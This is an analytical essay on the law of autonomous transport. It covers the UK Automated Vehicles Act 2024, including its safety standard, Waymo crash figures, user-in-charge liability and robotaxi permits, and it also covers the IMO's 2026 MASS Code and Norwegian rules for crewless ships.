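Cycling UK objects in *Self-driving vehicles* that the benchmark is unclear, because the same words already cause trouble in the legal definitions of careless and dangerous driving. This objection matters more after a crash, when a minister has to decide whether the vehicle fell below the standard, than at authorisation, when an examiner can work through a list of behaviours. Clinch and Chamberlayne, lawyers at the firm Stewarts, make a narrower complaint in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, that the instruction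 to "be considerate around" pedestrians and cyclists is weaker than the standard it is supposed to express.

### Can crash data show that a vehicle meets it?

Some respondents wanted a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. The department declined to set one, arguing that British pilots will be too small to yield statistically significant results for years and that crash rates vary with the type of road. Crash statistics also arrive too late to inform the initial decision on whether to allow a vehicle on the road.

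The best available figures come from Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet. The department cites two studies:

| Distance without a human driver | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 56.7 million miles in the United States, up to January 2025 | Human drivers | 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries; 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians; 82% fewer with cyclists and 82% fewer with motorcyclists |
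| 25.3 million miles | Insurance claims for the overall driving population | 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury |

Waymo did the first study and supplied the data for the second, though the first passed peer review and the second used a peer-reviewed method. The figures are also for software that is now almost two years old.

Both studies use drivers in general as the comparison group. The Act sets a higher benchmark, the careful and competent driver, and nobody keeps separate statistics on such drivers. An 85% reduction means about 15 serious crashes for every 100 that human drivers would have had over the same distance, so Waymo's cars would miss the benchmark only if careful and competent drivers had fewer than 15. That seems unlikely, since other people run into careful drivers too, but it is a guess.

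The 56.7 million miles are too few to show much about deaths. About five people die on British roads for every billion vehicle miles, and that rate would mean about 0.3 deaths over this distance. Even a fleet with no deaths would have to cover around 600 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was below average.

The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) records members' doubts that American results carry over to London, given how complex its streets are. San Francisco's former transport director had also questioned the operators' safety claims in evidence to the committee. Under principle 10 of the draft statement, any comparison with human drivers should use similar places and British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. Waymo's figures meet neither condition, and they are not evidence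 about another company's system.

A crash rate per mile cannot show whether the Act has met its other aim, safer roads overall. A robotaxi that replaces a bus journey adds a car to the road, so total injuries could rise even if each mile became safer.

The studies make it likely that a driverless fleet can do better than ordinary drivers in the places where Waymo operates, but they can't show that a given vehicle meets the British standard on British roads. The department relies on testing behaviour before authorisation and on the yearly performance report that section 38 requires afterwards. The tests can easily miss a failure that occurs once in a million miles, and someone may be hurt before the yearly report picks it up.

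### Who takes over the driver's duties

Every authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, which will probably be the manufacturer or the software developer. The entity has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to satisfy the self-driving test, and it must be competent, solvent and of good repute. If the vehicle commits a traffic infraction, the minister can order the entity to prevent a repetition, to compensate road users for loss or annoyance, or to pay a penalty. The minister can also suspend or withdraw the authorisation after a single infraction. These sanctions are civil and do not involve a criminal conviction.

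Some features work without anyone in the vehicle who could take over, as in an airport shuttle. The Act gives a licensed operator, also normally a company, general responsibility for "the detection of, and response to, problems" during these journeys. This duty to detect problems goes further than what German law requires of the technical supervisor, but how much further depends on licensing regulations that ministers have not yet made. The self-driving entity faces no sanctions for an infraction caused only by the operator's failure.

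Other features drive for part of a journey and then hand back control. While such a feature is on, the person in the driving seat is the "user-in-charge". Section 49 treats this person as the driver for the purposes of all legislation, and section 47 then grants immunity from any offence "arising from the way in which a vehicle is driven". It is a deeming clause with a large exception, and its effect is to preserve all the driver's other duties without anyone having to list them. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024) and the Act itself spell out some of what remains:

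- The user-in-charge needs a driving licence and must stay fit to drive.
- She must remain in a position to take control. If she climbs into the back seat while the car drives itself, she is still the driver in law, and the car is on the road without a person who can control it, which is an offence under section 34B.
- She is responsible for tolls and charges on the route, and for where the car is parked once she chooses to leave it.
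- She must not switch the feature on if the car is obviously in a dangerous state, or tamper with it so that it works outside the authorised places.
- She must take over when the car issues a "transition demand", a request to assume control within a set time.

It is less clear whether a user-in-charge may hold a phone. Doing so has little to do with the way the vehicle is driving, so on a literal reading the ban for drivers still applies. Section 50 lets ministers settle such points by regulation. Unlike a German driver using a Level 3 system, a user-in-charge has no duty to react to obvious problems that the car has not signalled.

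### A speeding car and an ignored request

Suppose the whole Act is in force. A woman is reading a novel while her car drives itself on a motorway. The car misses a temporary 50 mph sign and travels at 68 mph. Near the end of the motorway it issues a transition demand, but she keeps reading.

| What happens | The woman | The self-driving entity |
|---|---|---|
| The car speeds while driving itself | Immune, because speeding arises from the way the vehicle is driven | Faces an order, a penalty or the loss of its authorisation |
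| The car asks her to take over and the transition period is running | Still immune | Must ensure that the car keeps driving safely and legally, and answers for any infraction |
| The period ends and she has not reacted | Loses her immunity for what happens from then on | Must ensure that the car alerts her to the end of the period and copes safely with her failure to respond |
| The car stops abruptly in a live lane, contrary to its authorisation requirements | Immune again for offences that result from the stop | Faces sanctions for breaching the requirements |

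The burden of proof depends on the offence. If police charge her with speeding, she has to prove that she was the user-in-charge at the time and that no transition period had expired, so the car's own records are essential. For the abrupt stop, she only has to produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove her account beyond reasonable doubt.

The third row is ambiguous. Suppose the car continues at 68 mph after the transition period ends. According to the *Explanatory Notes*, the driver is then responsible for the outcome of not taking back control. But section 49 provides that the car's behaviour does not count as hers if she did not in fact bring it about. A court could convict her of speeding because the law treats her as driving, or it could hold her liable only for her own failure to act, perhaps as careless driving. The first reading better fits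 the purpose of the transition demand, but the text also allows the second.

Section 47 gives a person who takes the wheel in time immunity for offences that result from something the car did before the handover, provided they then drive as a careful and competent driver would. For example, they would be protected if a camera caught the car still speeding at 68 mph a second after they took over.

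An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, decides who pays for injuries. Under that Act, a motorcyclist hit by a car that is driving itself claims from the car's insurer, as the notes on the legal background to the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explain.

The British Act holds the self-driving entity responsible for how the vehicle drives, whereas Saudi Arabia puts that responsibility on the owner. Addleshaw Goddard's *Saudi Arabia's latest AV amendments* (2026) describes rules in force since 12 June 2026, under which the owner of a fully autonomous vehicle must obey road signs in the driver's place and is liable for accidents as if driving. A Saudi fleet owner therefore bears the cost of a software developer's mistakes unless its contract passes that cost back.

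### Passenger permits

Taxi and private hire law has its own requirements for a licensed driver, so a driverless taxi service needs more than a change to traffic law. Part 5 of the Act therefore creates a permit for automated passenger services, including trials. Under section 83, the law does not treat a permitted vehicle as a taxi, private hire car or bus while the permit holder uses it to provide a service in the permitted area. The vehicle itself still needs approval. Pilot schemes also use vehicle special orders, which exempt particular vehicles from the usual construction rules.

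The transport minister grants the permit but needs the consent of every local authority that would otherwise license the taxis or private hire cars. If an authority does not reply within six weeks, or refuses without written reasons, the Act treats it as having consented. The minister must also consult the emergency services and consider whether the permit will help people learn how to serve older and disabled passengers.

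*The Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations 2026* limit permits to five years. The first pilot permits will run for about 12 to 18 months, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport adopted Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations*. The minister can suspend a permit over serious safety concerns, repeated traffic disruption, or unacceptable delay to an emergency worker. In urgent cases, the minister can do so before hearing from the operator. The regulations apply to taxi-like services only in England.

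The London committee found that the vehicles on trial were not wheelchair accessible and that, without a driver, nobody would be there to help older or disabled passengers get in. It also had not heard convincing plans for passengers who fall ill or are assaulted during the journey. On these points, the Act only requires permit holders to publish reports on what they do for older and disabled passengers and for passenger safety generally. Any firmer duty has to come from the conditions of the individual permit.

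### What is in force, and who is driving now

Ministers are bringing the Act into force in stages. Since 1 January 2026, the offence of tampering with a vehicle has covered its self-driving software (Digital Policy Alert, *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*). The permit scheme took effect on 15 May, except for section 84, which provides for civil penalties against permit holders (Digital Policy Alert, *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*). A permit holder who breaks the conditions can therefore lose the permit but cannot yet receive a civil penalty. Neither step brought into force the provisions on authorisation, operator licensing or the immunity of the user-in-charge. Rules reserving certain marketing terms for authorised vehicles take effect on 7 January 2027 (Simmons & Simmons, *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime*, 2026).

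The consultation on the safety principles closed on 9 September. When the industry association techUK published *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* in October, the department still had to analyse the responses and Parliament had yet to vote. techUK expected the remaining consultation, on the wider framework, around the turn of the year. Insurers want that consultation to settle their access to vehicle data, since a claim can depend on whether the system or the person was driving. Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) puts broader deployment in 2027 or later.

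Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September under ordinary private hire licences, according to Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*. A licensed driver therefore sits at the wheel, ready to intervene and legally responsible for the whole journey. In the Act's terms, these cars are not travelling autonomously. Popa reported that no operator in London had completed the first stage of the permit process by then. Waymo had dozens of cars in the city in January, also with safety drivers, and the Chinese company Baidu plans a service through the ride-hailing app Lyft.

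A driverless taxi service in London needs Transport for London's consent. The London committee wants the power to grant permits to move to Transport for London as well. As of October, Transport for London had not published its criteria for consent or a date for publishing them. Once the minister asks about an application, it has six weeks to give reasons for refusing.

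## International shipping rules and the 2026 code for autonomous ships

Shipping has no counterpart to Article 34 bis, the clause that lets a country treat a self-driving car as having a driver. Many provisions of the maritime treaties assume that people are on board, and no amendment allows software or a crew on land to satisfy them. A voluntary code for ships that navigate themselves or are controlled from shore has been in effect since 1 July 2026. It still requires a master but allows the master to work from an office.

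### What the treaties demand

Four treaties matter most, and they differ in how plainly they require somebody to be on the ship.

- Article 94 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) requires not only a qualified master and officers in charge of each ship but also a crew that is appropriate, in qualifications and numbers, for the ship's type, size, machinery and equipment. The article doesn't say where these people must be. A government could even argue that if the equipment does all the work, the appropriate number of crew is zero, but it would still need a master and officers.
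- Under SOLAS, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (1974), governments must see to it that their ships are "sufficiently and efficiently manned". Each ship carries a safe manning document, which lists the minimum crew its flag State accepts. SOLAS sets no number, but many of its technical rules assume that somebody is there to fight a fire or take over from the autopilot.
- STCW, the 1978 convention on training, certification and watchkeeping, applies to seafarers serving on board. The certified officer in charge of the navigational watch must be physically present on the bridge or in a "directly associated location", such as the chartroom. Of the four treaties, this one has the plainest requirement of presence.
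- Rule 5 of the 1972 collision regulations (COLREG) requires the look-out "by sight and hearing", and it is open to argument whether that takes a person on board.

UNCLOS and SOLAS also require the master to help people in distress at sea. A ship with nobody aboard may reach them quickly but have no one to pull them out of the water.

### The scoping exercise

In 2018, IMO's Maritime Safety Committee, where governments negotiate ship safety rules, began assessing how far its treaties hindered autonomous ships. IMO's legal and facilitation committees reviewed their own treaties, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026).

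Volunteer governments went through the safety treaties provision by provision, once for each of four degrees of autonomy:

1. Seafarers on board operate the ship. Some processes run automatically, and at times unsupervised, but the crew can take control.
2. People elsewhere control the ship, with seafarers on board who can take over.
3. People elsewhere control the ship, and there are no seafarers on board.
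4. The ship's operating system makes decisions and determines actions by itself.

For each degree of autonomy, the reviewers asked whether a provision ruled out such ships, applied without difficulty, applied but needed amending or clarifying, or did not apply. They then looked for the best remedy, which could be an interpretation, an equivalent arrangement that the treaty already allowed, an amendment or a new instrument. They repeated the exercise for each degree because a provision such as the STCW rule about the bridge causes no trouble at degree one but is a serious obstacle at degree three.

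The committee finished in May 2021. Among the most urgent matters was the meaning of "master", "crew" and "responsible person" at degrees three and four, because these words recur across the treaties and a separate answer in each would have produced contradictions. The committee also had to settle whether a remote operator is a seafarer. To fill the gaps, IMO suggested a single new instrument, possibly a "MASS Code", suitable for all four degrees. (MASS stands for maritime autonomous surface ship.)

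### What the MASS Code covers

The committee adopted the MASS Code in May 2026, and the text is an annex to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026). The Code applies to cargo ships covered by chapter I of SOLAS, in practice those of 500 gross tonnage or more on international voyages. It does not apply to passenger ships, warships, high-speed cargo craft or government ships on non-commercial service. The resolution invites governments to apply the Code to smaller cargo ships as far as practicable.

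A MASS is "a ship which, to a varying degree, can operate independently of human interaction". The preamble narrows this vague definition a little, because more automation alone doesn't make a ship a MASS. The technology must augment or replace functions that the crew on board would otherwise perform. Even then, the Code applies only when the flag State considers compliance with the other rules "impracticable or insufficient", which leaves much to that State's judgment.

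The definitions replace the four degrees of autonomy with "modes of operation", which are set for each function and each phase of the voyage. A ship might leave harbour with a crew on the bridge, cross open water under remote control, and run its engine room automatically throughout. The Code covers the remote and automatic functions even while people on board handle the rest. This is an improvement on the degrees, since a single ship could have passed through three of them in one day.

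A function is "autonomous" if its equipment can determine control actions without human intervention, under specified conditions. These conditions, such as sea area, weather, traffic density and radio coverage, make up the ship's operational envelope. If the ship cannot stay within its envelope, it must enter a fallback state that its designers have defined in advance and can test. That state must not create an "intolerable" risk. It has the same purpose as the minimal-risk state in Germany's Road Traffic Act, although a ship in a busy strait usually cannot just stop.

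### A master on land

Under chapter 8, every MASS should have a human master, who answers for the ship in all its modes of operation and has the means to intervene. Chapter 14 adds the details:

- The master may be on board or at a remote operations centre.
- If there are "crew or persons on board", the master should be on board too.
- Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one is responsible at any given time.
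- A master who takes over needs enough time to understand the ship's situation before assuming responsibility.

The Code therefore settles most of the questions the scoping exercise raised about the word "master" without defining it. It divides "crew" into the "onboard crew", who are physically on the ship, and the "remote operator", a qualified person who operates some or all of the ship's functions from a centre. It does not define "responsible person".

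The master must approve the voyage plan and any change to it, and the system must alert the master when conditions call for a departure from the plan. But the system may alter course by itself to avoid a collision. People responsible for the ship's operation must "always be able and prepared to take over" autonomous functions, and must have ample time and information to do so. Germany requires less of its technical supervisor, who acts when the vehicle signals.

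Friedman, a specialist in the law of the sea, objects in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2026) that a ship under constant human oversight is hardly autonomous. She worked from the draft, but the adopted text has the same tension. The objection is weak logically, because an autonomous function can work without intervention while someone stands ready to intervene. It is stronger economically, because a shipowner saves little if every ship needs a full watch ashore. The savings therefore depend on how many ships one person can look after, and the Code sets no limit on that number. Each ship has one master, but the same master can be responsible for several ships. A remote operations centre that adds a second ship may have to reopen its approval, and the flag State can then impose a limit.

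A harder problem comes from the rule that a master must be on board whenever anyone else is. If a crewless container ship takes on a local pilot as it approaches a port, the pilot is a person on board, so the master, who is ashore, should now be on the ship. The same happens if the ship rescues people. Chapter 21 requires the ship to have a rescue plan, equipment that works without a crew, and a way for those rescued to talk to the remote operations centre. That chapter plainly assumes the master stays ashore, but chapter 14, read literally, requires the master to be on board. A flag State will presumably read "persons on board" as people who were meant to be travelling, but the text doesn't limit the phrase that way.

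### The remote operations centre

The centre needs a certificate and a safe manning document for each ship it operates, and it must be surveyed every year. If the ships fly different flags, each flag State that issued a manning document must approve the centre's overall watch plan. The ship's owner can run the centre or leave it to a specialist company with its own safety management system.

Several provisions replace what a crew has simply by being on the bridge. Only one location may control the ship at a time, and both the ship and the centre must show which one has control. Operators must know the state of the radio link at any moment. The link must keep its full capacity if one component fails, and if it degrades too far, the ship must be able to enter a fallback state. Anyone entitled to control navigation must be able to override the navigation system immediately, by a simple means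 that works independently of it. The ship's systems must log enough data, including automated decisions, to reconstruct the operation, and keep it for at least 30 days.

A flag State has jurisdiction over its ships wherever they sail, but it has no police powers in a remote operations centre in another country, and the Code cannot give it any. If a remote master there ignores an order to stop, the flag State can withdraw the certificate that allows the centre to operate the ship, but it needs the host country's help to act against the master.

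### Approval against a conventional ship

The standard for approval is the "level of safety, security and environmental protection that is expected of a conventional ship". The applicant, whom the Code calls the submitter, reaches it in stages:

1. It describes the ship, its operational envelope and the role of people in a "concept of operations", and does a first risk assessment.
2. It submits a full risk assessment, a summary of which tasks fall to people and which to machines, and a plan for testing. It also submits a "regulatory gap analysis", which lists every deviation from the existing rules and explains why the alternative is equivalent.
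3. It tests the systems. Simulation helps, but it should not replace full-scale tests. The flag State can issue provisional certificates so that the ship can sail in a limited area meanwhile.
4. The flag State gives its final approval, and a surveyor inspects the ship before it gets its safety certificate.
5. If the ship or its operation changes later, the submitter repeats the affected part of the risk assessment.

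Like the German and British road standards, this standard compares the machine with what people already do. But Britain chose a good driver for the comparison, whereas "a conventional ship" may be a well-run new vessel or a worn-out old one. The Code gives no expected accident rate for a conventional ship, and the submitter and the flag State agree the detailed criteria between them. The two kinds of ship also face different risks. With no crew aboard, an engine-room fire can't kill anyone on the ship, but nobody can put it out by hand, and the ship may drift into others.

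The standard's weakest point is that shipowners can choose their flag. A government that wants more ships on its register has a reason to accept a thin gap analysis, and other governments may lack the staff to judge even a thorough one. According to IMO, delegations in the committee warned that many developing countries were short of technical expertise and of institutions able to oversee autonomous ships.

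### A voluntary code among binding treaties

The Code's provisions use "should", and the resolution "invites" governments to give effect to them. By its own terms the Code supplements SOLAS and the other instruments, and both the Code and the use of these ships must conform to international law, including UNCLOS. The Code therefore cannot release a flag State from a treaty duty, and a ship that complied with the whole Code could still breach STCW.

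The Code's effect depends on the treaty. SOLAS lets a flag State grant certain exemptions and accept equivalent arrangements, and the Code gives governments a common method for using that power. It also requires the exemptions and equivalents to appear on the ship's SOLAS certificates. In COLREG, Rule 1 allows special arrangements for lights, shapes and sound-signalling equipment on unusual vessels, but not for the look-out. UNCLOS has no exemption for the master, so a master on land is allowed only if "in charge of" can be read to include one. That reading is reasonable, because the words describe responsibility and not a place.

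STCW posed the most difficulty. MarineLink's *IMO Agrees on Relevance of STCW to Autonomous Shipping* reports that an IMO joint working group had earlier concluded that the convention applies to seafarers on an autonomous ship but not to masters and operators ashore, which left remote watchkeeping without a treaty standard. The adopted text requires remote operators to have qualifications at least equal to those under STCW. It also lets a flag State treat the remote operations centre as "a directly associated location to the navigational bridge", wording taken from the STCW presence rule.

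This works like a deeming clause, but it is in a voluntary instrument and concerns a rule in a binding one. One delegation objected that the paragraph should not change mandatory bridge watchkeeping rules, and that there was too little experience with remote centres to equate them with a bridge. The working group kept the paragraph anyway. The objection seems right as a matter of law. STCW names the chartroom because an officer there can be back on the bridge in seconds, which is impossible from an office several hundred miles away. Governments can agree to read a treaty generously, but a country that disagrees isn't bound by the Code's reading.

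Other countries therefore keep some freedom to refuse these ships. Governments must generally accept each other's SOLAS certificates, but the MASS certificate isn't one of them. The resolution urges governments to facilitate the operation of ships that they are satisfied comply with the code. A country can turn a foreign ship away from its ports, but it has less freedom to do so in its territorial sea. There, UNCLOS gives foreign ships a right of innocent passage and bars coastal States from imposing their own manning rules on them, unless the rules give effect to generally accepted international standards. Whether a crewless ship meets those standards is disputed. One delegation told the committee that its country reserved the right to regulate the entry of such ships into its waters.

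Friedman adds two worries about UNCLOS. The first is that a ship whose sensors gather information about the coast, even unintentionally, might lose its right of innocent passage. This worry is serious, since a crewless ship records far more than a human lookout. The second is that pollution caused by a machine might not count as pollution under UNCLOS, which defines it as something that people introduce into the sea. This is less persuasive, because the definition covers what people introduce "directly or indirectly", and people built the ship, sent it out and serve as its master.

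### Can cameras and microphones keep a look-out?

Suppose a cargo ship with nobody on board, but with cameras and microphones on its mast, is crossing a fishing ground in fog. A small wooden boat ahead hardly shows on radar, but its skipper is sounding the horn. Under Rule 19 of COLREG, a vessel that hears a fog signal apparently ahead must slow to the minimum speed at which it can hold its course, unless it has established that there is no risk of collision.

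On the wider reading, this equipment can satisfy Rule 5. The rule places the duty on the "vessel" and names no person. Its purpose is a full appraisal of the situation and of the risk of collision, and a thermal camera may serve that purpose better than eyes do at night. SOLAS already provides for listening through microphones, since a ship with a totally enclosed bridge must normally have a sound reception system so that the officer inside can hear signals and tell where they come from. The officer hears those signals through a loudspeaker, and the ship is still treated as having a look-out.

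On the stricter reading, Rule 5 requires a human look-out, because it demands sight and hearing "as well as" all available means. On this reading, cameras and microphones, like radar, are additional means, so a ship that has nothing else does not meet the requirement for sight and hearing. The STCW Code also treats the look-out as a person, who must give the task full attention and have no duties that interfere with it. Even on an enclosed bridge, the microphone relays sound to a person, who can also step outside.

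If the microphones feed a remote operator who hears the horn and orders the ship to slow down, the wider reading is the better one, because a person is seeing and hearing and Rule 5 doesn't say from where. If they feed only the navigation software, a court would have to accept detection by a machine as hearing. The software may not even detect the horn, since most autonomous navigation systems cannot yet evaluate sound signals or radio calls, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026). A ship that continues at full speed because its software did not respond to the horn does not comply with Rule 5 under either reading.

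Relying on a remote operator as the lookout also leaves a gap, because Rule 5 applies "at all times", including when the satellite link fails. The ship then enters its fallback state, perhaps holding its position, and only the software monitors its surroundings until the link returns.

The MASS Code leaves open whether a navigation system's situational awareness counts as a look-out. Chapter 16 requires compliance with COLREG and requires the system to maintain "adequate situational awareness" by continuously monitoring all information necessary for safe navigation, but it has no specific test for hearing a horn. The flag State therefore decides the question when it approves the ship, and a court may decide differently after a collision. A poor look-out is a standard ground for blaming a ship, and the flag State's certificate would be evidence of care but would not bind the judge.

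### From voluntary to mandatory

The committee plans to make the rules binding by adding a new chapter XVI to SOLAS. SOLAS amendments normally take effect by silence, much as in the Vienna road convention. Governments count as having accepted them unless more than a third object, or objecting governments hold at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. The committee's road map has these steps:

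- From 2026, an "experience-building phase", in which governments and industry report how the voluntary Code works in practice.
- In 2028, the start of work on the mandatory code.
- By 1 July 2030, adoption, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026).
- On 1 January 2032, entry into force.

Several delegations thought 2032 was unrealistic for a mandatory code and proposed 2036. The working group called 2032 ambitious but kept it, with the option of revisiting it later. The Maritime Executive's forecast of a mandatory code as early as 2028 doesn't fit this plan.

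In May the working group ran out of time to draft a framework for the experience-building phase, so the committee postponed the work to its next session. As of 5 December that session had not yet begun. It runs from 14 to 18 December 2026, according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026). The working group is due to draft the framework, a reporting template, specifications for a data repository and precise requests to the sub-committees that will review the Code. The SOLAS amendments up for adoption at the session concern chapters II-1 and V, not the planned chapter XVI.

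The quality of the evidence depends on how many ships take part, and so far few have. Japan reported trials with four vessels and two remote centres, and Russia reported on ships under its own flag. If most data come from a handful of governments that promote the technology, the mandatory code will be based mainly on their experience. Some delegations wanted the experience-building phase to take account of port and coastal States and of the countries that supply seafarers. The Cook Islands asked how IMO would ensure that seafarers who lose their jobs, especially those from developing countries, have a fair transition to other work.

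A new SOLAS chapter would bind the parties to SOLAS, but it would not by itself change the look-out rule in COLREG (Rule 5), the watchkeeping rule in STCW or the master's role in UNCLOS. For training and watchkeeping, the committee has agreed to develop guidance during the experience-building phase and mandatory standards in "an appropriate IMO instrument" later. It has no comparable plan for the look-out rule. Until 2032 at the earliest, a shipowner who wants to sail without a crew needs permission under national law, and a few flag States have created permits for this.

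## Ships without a master on board in Norwegian and French law

Norway and France both have vessels at sea with nobody on board, but they regulate them differently. Norway kept its rules on masters and crews and lets its authorities approve exceptions for individual ships. France created a new legal category for small uncrewed craft, with a captain who works ashore, and amended its ordinary ship safety rules to cover larger autonomous ships.

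### The people Norwegian law expects on board

Norway's *Ship Safety and Security Act* (2007) governs crews. Sections 15 and 16 are the legal basis for *Manning Regulations 09* (2009), under which the Norwegian Maritime Authority, the agency that supervises Norwegian ships, sets a minimum crew for each ship. The company that runs the ship bears the main liability. According to Vik and Stange's *Land Ahoy!* (2021), the company must ensure that the ship's construction and operation comply with the Act, and that the master and others "working on board" obey the law. The company answers for the ship's operation wherever its staff work, but the personal duties of an engineer who monitors the machinery from an office are less certain, because he isn't working on board.

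The Maritime Code of 1994 contains the master's traditional duties, such as ensuring that the ship is seaworthy, navigating it with good seamanship and helping people in distress. It also makes the *reder* liable for damage that the master, the crew or others working for the ship cause negligently. The Norwegian Maritime Authority's *Excerpts from the Norwegian Maritime Code* (1994) explain this untranslatable term as the person or company that runs the vessel for its own account, typically the owner. A master ashore still works for the ship, so the liability rule applies to his mistakes without much difficulty. The rule is harder to apply to a navigation system's mistakes, because software cannot be negligent and the injured party has to find a person who was.

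A third statute, the *Act relating to ports and navigable waters* (published in English by the Norwegian Coastal Administration, 2019), governs traffic and pilotage. A master who becomes aware of a danger to navigation must warn nearby vessels (section 11). If a vessel is in danger, the ministry can order its owner, reder or master to change course or anchor, and can order the master and crew to help (section 20). During pilotage the master stays responsible even after handing the controls to the pilot (section 22). A master ashore could do most of this by radio and camera, but could not physically help on deck. Section 23 already allows the pilot to work from either the bridge or "a location from which the pilotage can best be conducted".

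### Permission to sail without a pilot

The express obstacle in this third statute was the pilot. Where pilotage is compulsory, a vessel must use a licensed pilot or a navigator with a pilot exemption certificate, a personal qualification for particular ships and waters. Software can hold neither. Regjeringen (2018), the Norwegian government, concluded in a consultation paper that pilotage law had to change to make autonomous coastal sailing possible. The 2019 Act therefore added a third option, a "permission for autonomous coastal sailing", which the reder applies for under section 25. It is a permission clause, and the ministry may attach terms such as:

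- inspections and step-by-step testing;
- requirements for the navigation and manoeuvring system;
- limits on the sailing itself;
- a requirement that the people who test and operate the vessel know the waters and consult a pilot.

The permission covers named vessels in named fairways or areas. The ministry must refuse it if the vessel cannot navigate safely there, or if "there might be a risk" to life, the environment or property. Read literally, the second condition would exclude every ship, because any ship might pose some risk. It presumably means a risk greater than that of an ordinary piloted ship, but the Act contains no such comparison. Germany's requirement that a driverless vehicle endanger nobody has the same defect.

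Once the vessel is sailing, the authority can change or revoke the permission if safety turns out to be substantially worse than it expected, if the preconditions lapse or if the reder breaks the terms. In doing so, it must weigh the reder's financial loss. Inspectors may also enter the places from which people steer or monitor these vessels.

Section 25 entitles the shipowner (reder) to sail "without a pilot". It contains nothing about sailing without a master or crew, and section 21 still makes the master and the shipowner responsible for complying with the pilotage rules. A shipowner who wants to sail with no one on the bridge therefore needs a second approval, from the Maritime Authority.

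### What the shipowner has to prove

The agency described its approach in a circular of August 2020, the Norwegian Maritime Authority's *Føringer i forbindelse med bygging eller installering av automatisert funksjonalitet* (2020), on ships that are to be autonomous or wholly or partly remote-controlled. By its own terms the circular was valid until the end of 2025 at most. It refers to the manning and watchkeeping regulations and to IMO's 2013 guidelines on approving alternatives to the rules. Under those guidelines an application goes through these steps:

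1. The owner submits a preliminary design and identifies the rules from which it departs.
2. The owner analyses the risks of each departure and agrees with the authority on how to judge them.
3. The authority approves the preliminary design, with conditions if necessary.
4. The owner tests the final design, and the authority approves it if it is at least as safe as a ship that follows the rules.

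The criterion is again a comparison with what people already do, and the owner has to supply the evidence. Reach Subsea, a Norwegian survey company, did this for its Reach Remote vessels, which are 24 metres long and inspect the seabed with nobody on board. Its manager Bjørg Mathisen Døving said the company had to convince the authorities that its control was as good as or better than on crewed vessels (Fenstad 2026, *Reach måtte bevise at de hadde kontroll uten folk om bord*). Two Reach Remote vessels now sail, in the North Sea and in Australian waters. Their small size and lack of cargo probably made the case easier.

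Case-by-case proof suits a technology without standard rules, but it is expensive, and each applicant has to argue its own case until the authority has seen enough ships to write general requirements.

### Yara Birkeland, one post at a time

The electric container ship Yara Birkeland takes fertiliser from a factory in Porsgrunn to the port of Brevik, a trip of about an hour. When it entered service, Ship Technology reported that two years of testing would lead to certification as an autonomous ship. The approvals took longer than that:

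- In spring 2022 the ship began commercial operation, according to Infomarine's *Yara Birkeland, world’s 1st fully electric autonomous containership* (2025). It started out with a crew of five.
- In March 2023 it made its first fully autonomous voyage, under human supervision.
- In 2024 Kongsberg Maritime, which supplies the technology, received approval in principle to move the chief engineer ashore. It came from DNV, a classification society, which is a private body that checks ships against technical rules. By then the crew was down to three.
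- In July 2025 the project obtained approval for an engineer ashore to look after one vessel, and in October for two vessels per operator, as Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* reports.
- In February 2026 a trial with three vessels began. The other two are Marit and Therese, electric ships that carry goods for the grocery company ASKO.
- By June 2026 all three sailed without a chief engineer on board. That leaves a master and a navigator on Yara Birkeland.

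The engineer works in a control centre in Horten, where he can monitor and control the power, ballast and deck machinery of all three ships. His screen normally shows an overview and switches to one ship when something goes wrong there. If several ships have problems at once, another remote crew takes over responsibility for some of them, according to *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land*, by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF. SINTEF expects the project to seek approval for moving the navigator ashore next, and then the captain.

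So far the saving is small, from nine people on three ships to six on board and one ashore. A larger saving depends on moving the master and navigator ashore too. The trial is weaker evidence for that than it may look, because they stayed on board during the tests, in constant contact with the engineer by radio and camera. Kenneth Vestly, who worked the first three-ship shift, said it worked because of the dialogue with the crew, which would be impossible with nobody on board.

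Accounts differ on why the process has been slow. Yara attributed its three-person crew to "regulatory issues", and Kongsberg said people were on the bridge to comply with the law. But An-Magritt Ryste, a director at Kongsberg Maritime, told Ship Technology that the main cause was a conservative shipping industry and that the company would not put all the blame on regulators. Both explanations fit the record. The law kept people on the bridge. Kongsberg Maritime also expected full approval in 2024, but it came in stages from July 2025, after tests of procedures as well as equipment.

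### A ferry contract and 1,009 seafarers

The Norwegian state is also promoting automation through its ferry contracts. For the Lavik–Oppedal crossing, the public roads administration planned self-driving ferries from autumn 2026, with seafarers monitoring them. Tu.no's *Griper kapteinen inn når en selvkjørende ferge feiler?*, an opinion piece by safety researchers, objects to the contract terms, which require the ferry company to log every human intervention. In the year after the start, at least 10% of departures must run without intervention, and the ferries must go five days in a row without any. By 2034, the requirements rise to 80% of departures and 20 days in a row. A company that falls too far short loses 12 million kroner. This amount grows each year, and the total over the contract could reach 240 million.

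The researchers expect any captain to intervene in an obvious emergency. They worry that a penalty makes captains more reluctant to take over in doubtful cases, and that captains who never steer get worse at it. These concerns seem right for the later years. A 10% target leaves a captain free to take the controls on most departures, but an 80% target doesn't, and 20 days without intervention would rule out practice on those days. The law requires the reder to take all measures necessary to prevent harm, so the contract penalises an act that the law may require.

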